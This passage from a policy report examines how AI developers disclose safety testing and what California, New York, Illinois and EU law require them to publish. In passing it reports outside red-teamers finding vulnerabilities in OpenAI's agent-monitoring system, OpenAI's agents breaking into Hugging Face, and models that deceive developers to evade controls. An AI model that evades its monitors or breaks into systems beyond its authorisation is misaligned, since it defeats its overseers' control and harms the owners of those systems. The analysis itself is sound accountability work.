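| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any passage, or the entire review |
| Automated-research section, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. But even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because if a company could block a review without anyone knowing it existed, readers would see only the reviews the company was willing to allow. The November terms are better in this respect because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

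A company needs a chance to correct errors in an outside review and remove real secrets. It can have this without a veto over publication if the reviewer announces the review when it begins, publishes the overall conclusion, whatever it is, and states how much the company removed. A company that disagrees can publish a reply.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices, including by evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

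Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in assessing frontier models and independence from the company, which means they can't own shares in it. For a large firm such as Accenture, readers would also want to know what other business it does with Anthropic. SecureBio could matter most for the gap in biology, because it has the expertise both to test the models and to review the evidence Anthropic withholds.

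The reports published in October and November did not result from this pledge. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before the announcement and did not have the new access. McCandlish wrote that METR's longer investigation also started well before the pledge and was separate from it.

Besides signing its agreements with four evaluators, OpenAI let an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spend three weeks trying to defeat the internal system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehavior. In October 2026 METR reported that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic in a similar three-week exercise in March. An outsider could not have found these weaknesses from either company's public reports.

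## What the law makes developers disclose

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of each new model's test results, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. The European Union requires developers to give regulators more detail than any of the three states does, but to publish less. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how long its red-teamers worked, which version of the model they tested, or what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

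### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

The law's main section, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

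The developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the section does not require a number. A definition that relies on the word "meaningful", like OpenAI's for its High level in biology, would probably be enough. The developer must also comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce an exact promise made there.

Before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, the developer must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize:

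- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

A system card that contains all this counts as the report. The law would now prohibit some of the gaps seen in 2025, such as the late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card for GPT-4.1. It covers every new frontier model, including those a company doesn't consider significant. Developers still have some discretion over updates, because each company's framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

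### Redactions and false statements in California

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

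These rules are stricter than most companies' past practice, but they have a large gap because the law requires a summary of the test results, and a summary normally leaves things out. A company that blacks out its threshold in a model report has to explain why, but if it omits the threshold entirely, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, it can argue that it has redacted nothing and owes no explanation. Most of the missing details described in earlier sections were omitted rather than blacked out.

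SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, so bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent.

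### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The replacement brought the law much closer to California's.

The first version was stricter about testing. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* shows that this version required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers did not have to publish these records but had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The first version also banned knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the required documents, so a company could have broken the rule by leaving out a bad result, even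 if everything it wrote was true.

The final text has no replication requirement, and its ban on misleading statements does not mention omissions. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists nearly the same subjects for the framework as California, and has the same four summaries and redaction rules. Unlike California, New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. A regulator could use that requirement to challenge a framework made up of phrases such as "rigorous testing". The requirement applies only to the framework, so developers can still just summarize test results.

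*Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York can also add to its requirements without passing another law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the final version, set up an office to carry out the act and allowed it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could set a standard format and minimum content for the summaries the bill requires. The bill sets neither, although its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

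### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois copied most of California's wording and added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted section on frameworks and reports does not require them.

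The developer must give the Illinois auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. It may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and take no notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

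This audit checks compliance, not how dangerous a model is. If a company promises one weak biology test in its framework and runs it, the auditor can report full compliance. But the audit covers the whole section of the act, including its ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a public claim about red-teaming with the unredacted record and report that the claim was misleading. No outsider has a legal right to do this in California or New York.

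Illinois also requires the summaries of test results to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to collect results from many companies, but it would not make vague statements more informative.

The White House accord of September 2026 is meant to bring in something similar sooner. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

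### Information that goes only to state officials

Large developers must also send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In New York and Illinois, both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from freedom of information laws. Developers must report such incidents within 72 hours in those two states and within 15 days in California. The public will get anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

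Some of the test failures described earlier might not count as critical incidents. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, an incident must involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under these laws, the duty to report a similar break-in would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the developer and how much that added to the catastrophic risk.

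The states set a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm, which is thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that assessed only risks of that size could overlook an attack that killed 200 people, which the states would count as catastrophic.

### What the EU requires in private and in public

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between what a developer must give the authorities and what it must publish. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission said that every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and provide it to authorities or to companies that build on the model. The provider has to publish only a summary of the content used to train the model, which helps copyright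 holders but does not cover tests for biological or cyber capabilities.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, have further duties. Arab 48 lists evaluations and adversarial testing, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from cyberattacks. An annex to the Act requires their technical documentation to include a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results, and of any red-teaming. This documentation is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, so officials could learn how a company tested a model even if the public could not.

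Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published model report should include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published.

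| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Public framework** | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No |
| **Public test results** | Summary | Summary | Machine-readable summary | No |
| **Redactions** | Developer must explain them | Developer must explain them | Developer must explain them, and the auditor sees the full text | No public test report to redact |
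| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Yearly audit | AI Office can evaluate models itself |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million.

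### One sentence tested against each law

Suppose a large developer publishes only this sentence about dangerous capabilities: "Experts red-teamed the model and found no significant uplift." The answers below are analysis, not legal advice.

| Law | Would the sentence meet the public duty? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | It does not reveal whether the experts were outsiders, and it omits the other dangers and the other steps under the framework |
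| New York | Probably not | The required summaries are the same |
| Illinois | Probably not | The required summaries are the same, and they must be machine-readable |
| EU AI Act | The duty does not arise | The Act does not require developers to publish test results |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, where a summary is due | It leaves out the safeguards |

The developer could fix most of this in a minute. An imaginary report might read:

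> Our staff and one outside firm red-teamed the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found no significant uplift. Our staff also tested it for autonomous cyberattacks and for attempts to evade our control. It reached none of our thresholds. As our framework requires, our safety committee reviewed the results and the safeguards before release.

That passage covers all four summaries the states require, and a court might well accept it. Readers still would not know who the experts were, how long they spent, whether the model was refusing their questions, or how much uplift the company would consider significant. The state laws require a large developer to publish something, but they do not ensure that readers can check it.

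The same passage could break the law if it were misleading. If the outside firm had spent one afternoon with a model that refused to answer most of its questions, every word might be true, but readers would probably assume the testing was more serious. An attorney general could argue that the passage was materially misleading. The developer would answer that it wrote in good faith and that nobody had told it how much testing "red-teamed" implies.

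### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. They let it evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

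Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Arab 48 instead reported that the 30 or more companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's version seems more likely because it explains why the AI Office chose those companies.

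The Commission was reviewing replies in October. A request for information requires a company to produce documents, with possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers, but it does not mean that the company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The safety requests could therefore give the Commission many of the details missing from public reports, although the public may never see them.

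The Commission has also warned that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said this on September 11, when a reporter asked whether the Act was any use against the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He replied that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The office in charge of New York's law has opened an online portal and told large developers to register by January 1, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. The law gives citizens no right to sue, so those who think a developer has misled them will have to persuade that unit to act. Illinois also bars private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California also leaves the penalties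 to its Attorney General, but its law does not expressly rule out private suits.

### Whether the rules discourage exact claims

A ban on false statements could push developers toward the vague wording that makes their reports hard to check. Exact claims are easier to prove false, so a lawyer could advise a developer to avoid them. Suppose a company reports that its model raised novices' scores by 12 points, and someone later finds a grading error that changes the figure to 20. The published figure was wrong, but if the company had written "no significant uplift" instead, it could still argue that 20 points is not significant.

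The good-faith exception answers much of this objection. A company that published the 12 points along with its method and margin of error would have good evidence that its claim was reasonable at the time. The vague claim is also riskier than it looks, because the state laws ban misleading statements as well as false ones. A company is in a better legal position if it admits that its experts had one afternoon than if it lets readers assume they had a month.

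The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Listed companies publish exact revenue figures every quarter, even though investors can sue over false ones. But accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while developers have none for what counts as significant uplift. A reporting standard would make exact claims less risky for developers, because they could show that they had followed it.

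The objection is stronger for promises about the future. In all three states, the good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. If a large developer finished promised tests three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, it would now technically have broken its framework and could face a penalty, even if it had been honest. An attorney general would probably ignore a three-day delay, and any fine would have to reflect the severity of the violation. But a cautious lawyer might delete the deadline from the next version of the framework, which the law permits if the company publishes a justification.

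Legislators could reduce that temptation by excusing minor lapses that a company promptly discloses. They could also give companies less choice about what to report. New York's new office might use its rulemaking power to require developers to report the number of testers, the hours they worked, the model version and the result that would have crossed the threshold. Developers could redact these details only on grounds the law already allows, and would have to explain any they left out.
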